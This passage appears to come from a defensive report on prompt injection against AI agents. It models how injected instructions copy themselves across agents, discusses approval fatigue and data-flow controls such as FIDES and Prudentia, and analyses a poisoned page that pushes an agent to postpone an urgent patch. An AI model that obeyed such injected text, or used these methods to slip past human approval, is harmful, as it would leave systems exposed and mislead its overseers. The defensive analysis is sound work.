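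These limits work even if the model obeys an injected instruction. In the earlier formula for self-copying text, R = n × f × c, they reduce c, the share of successful attacks that leave a new working copy. If agents read each copy 20 times and obey it 12.8% of the time, R falls below 1 when fewer than about 39% of successful attacks leave a working copy. Even an imperfect write limit could stop an instruction from spreading.

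### Approval fatigue and urgent patches

Human approval is useful only if the person looks at what they are approving. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they start accepting them without reading. An engineer whose agent asks before every command would soon click "yes" out of habit.

Data-flow tracking can reduce approval requests, because a person needs to review only the actions that the software's rules can't clear. Kolluri and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with o3-mini. An ordinary agent that required approval for every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. Adding data-flow checks cut this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. Their design, Prudentia, gives the planner the rules so that it can avoid unnecessary violations. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1%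 for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a text once, instead of approving each action that follows from it. For a harmless email containing ten tasks, this replaces ten requests with one. It would be dangerous for a writeup, because an engineer might vouch for the stranger's page when its steps look safe to run, and the software would then also trust the sentence about the guard. A security team could let people approve particular steps from a page without changing the label on its claims.

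The study measured how often people would have to review an agent's actions, but assumed they would approve the legitimate ones and stop the malicious ones. An approver who sees only the agent's summary has no independent evidence. For a request to postpone the Quillserve patch, the approval screen should show which sources support the claim, how far the company trusts them and what the tests found. Software should fill in those details from the labels so that text on a poisoned page can't supply them.

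Review also takes time. If an agent makes ten requests in sequence and each waits 20 minutes for approval, the delay adds up to more than three hours. After React2Shell became public, defenders had around 30 hours before a working exploit appeared. That delay might have been tolerable on the first day, but it would have been much riskier on the second, when anyone could copy the exploit.

The company can have patching go ahead on the normal emergency schedule unless a person agrees to postpone it, so that a slow approval leaves the server protected. Engineers could also approve easily reversed temporary measures in advance, such as blocking outside access to a vulnerable feature. Some patches break services and need testing first, so a person would still have to weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of an attack. But work on the patch could start before the agent determines whether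 the guard exists.
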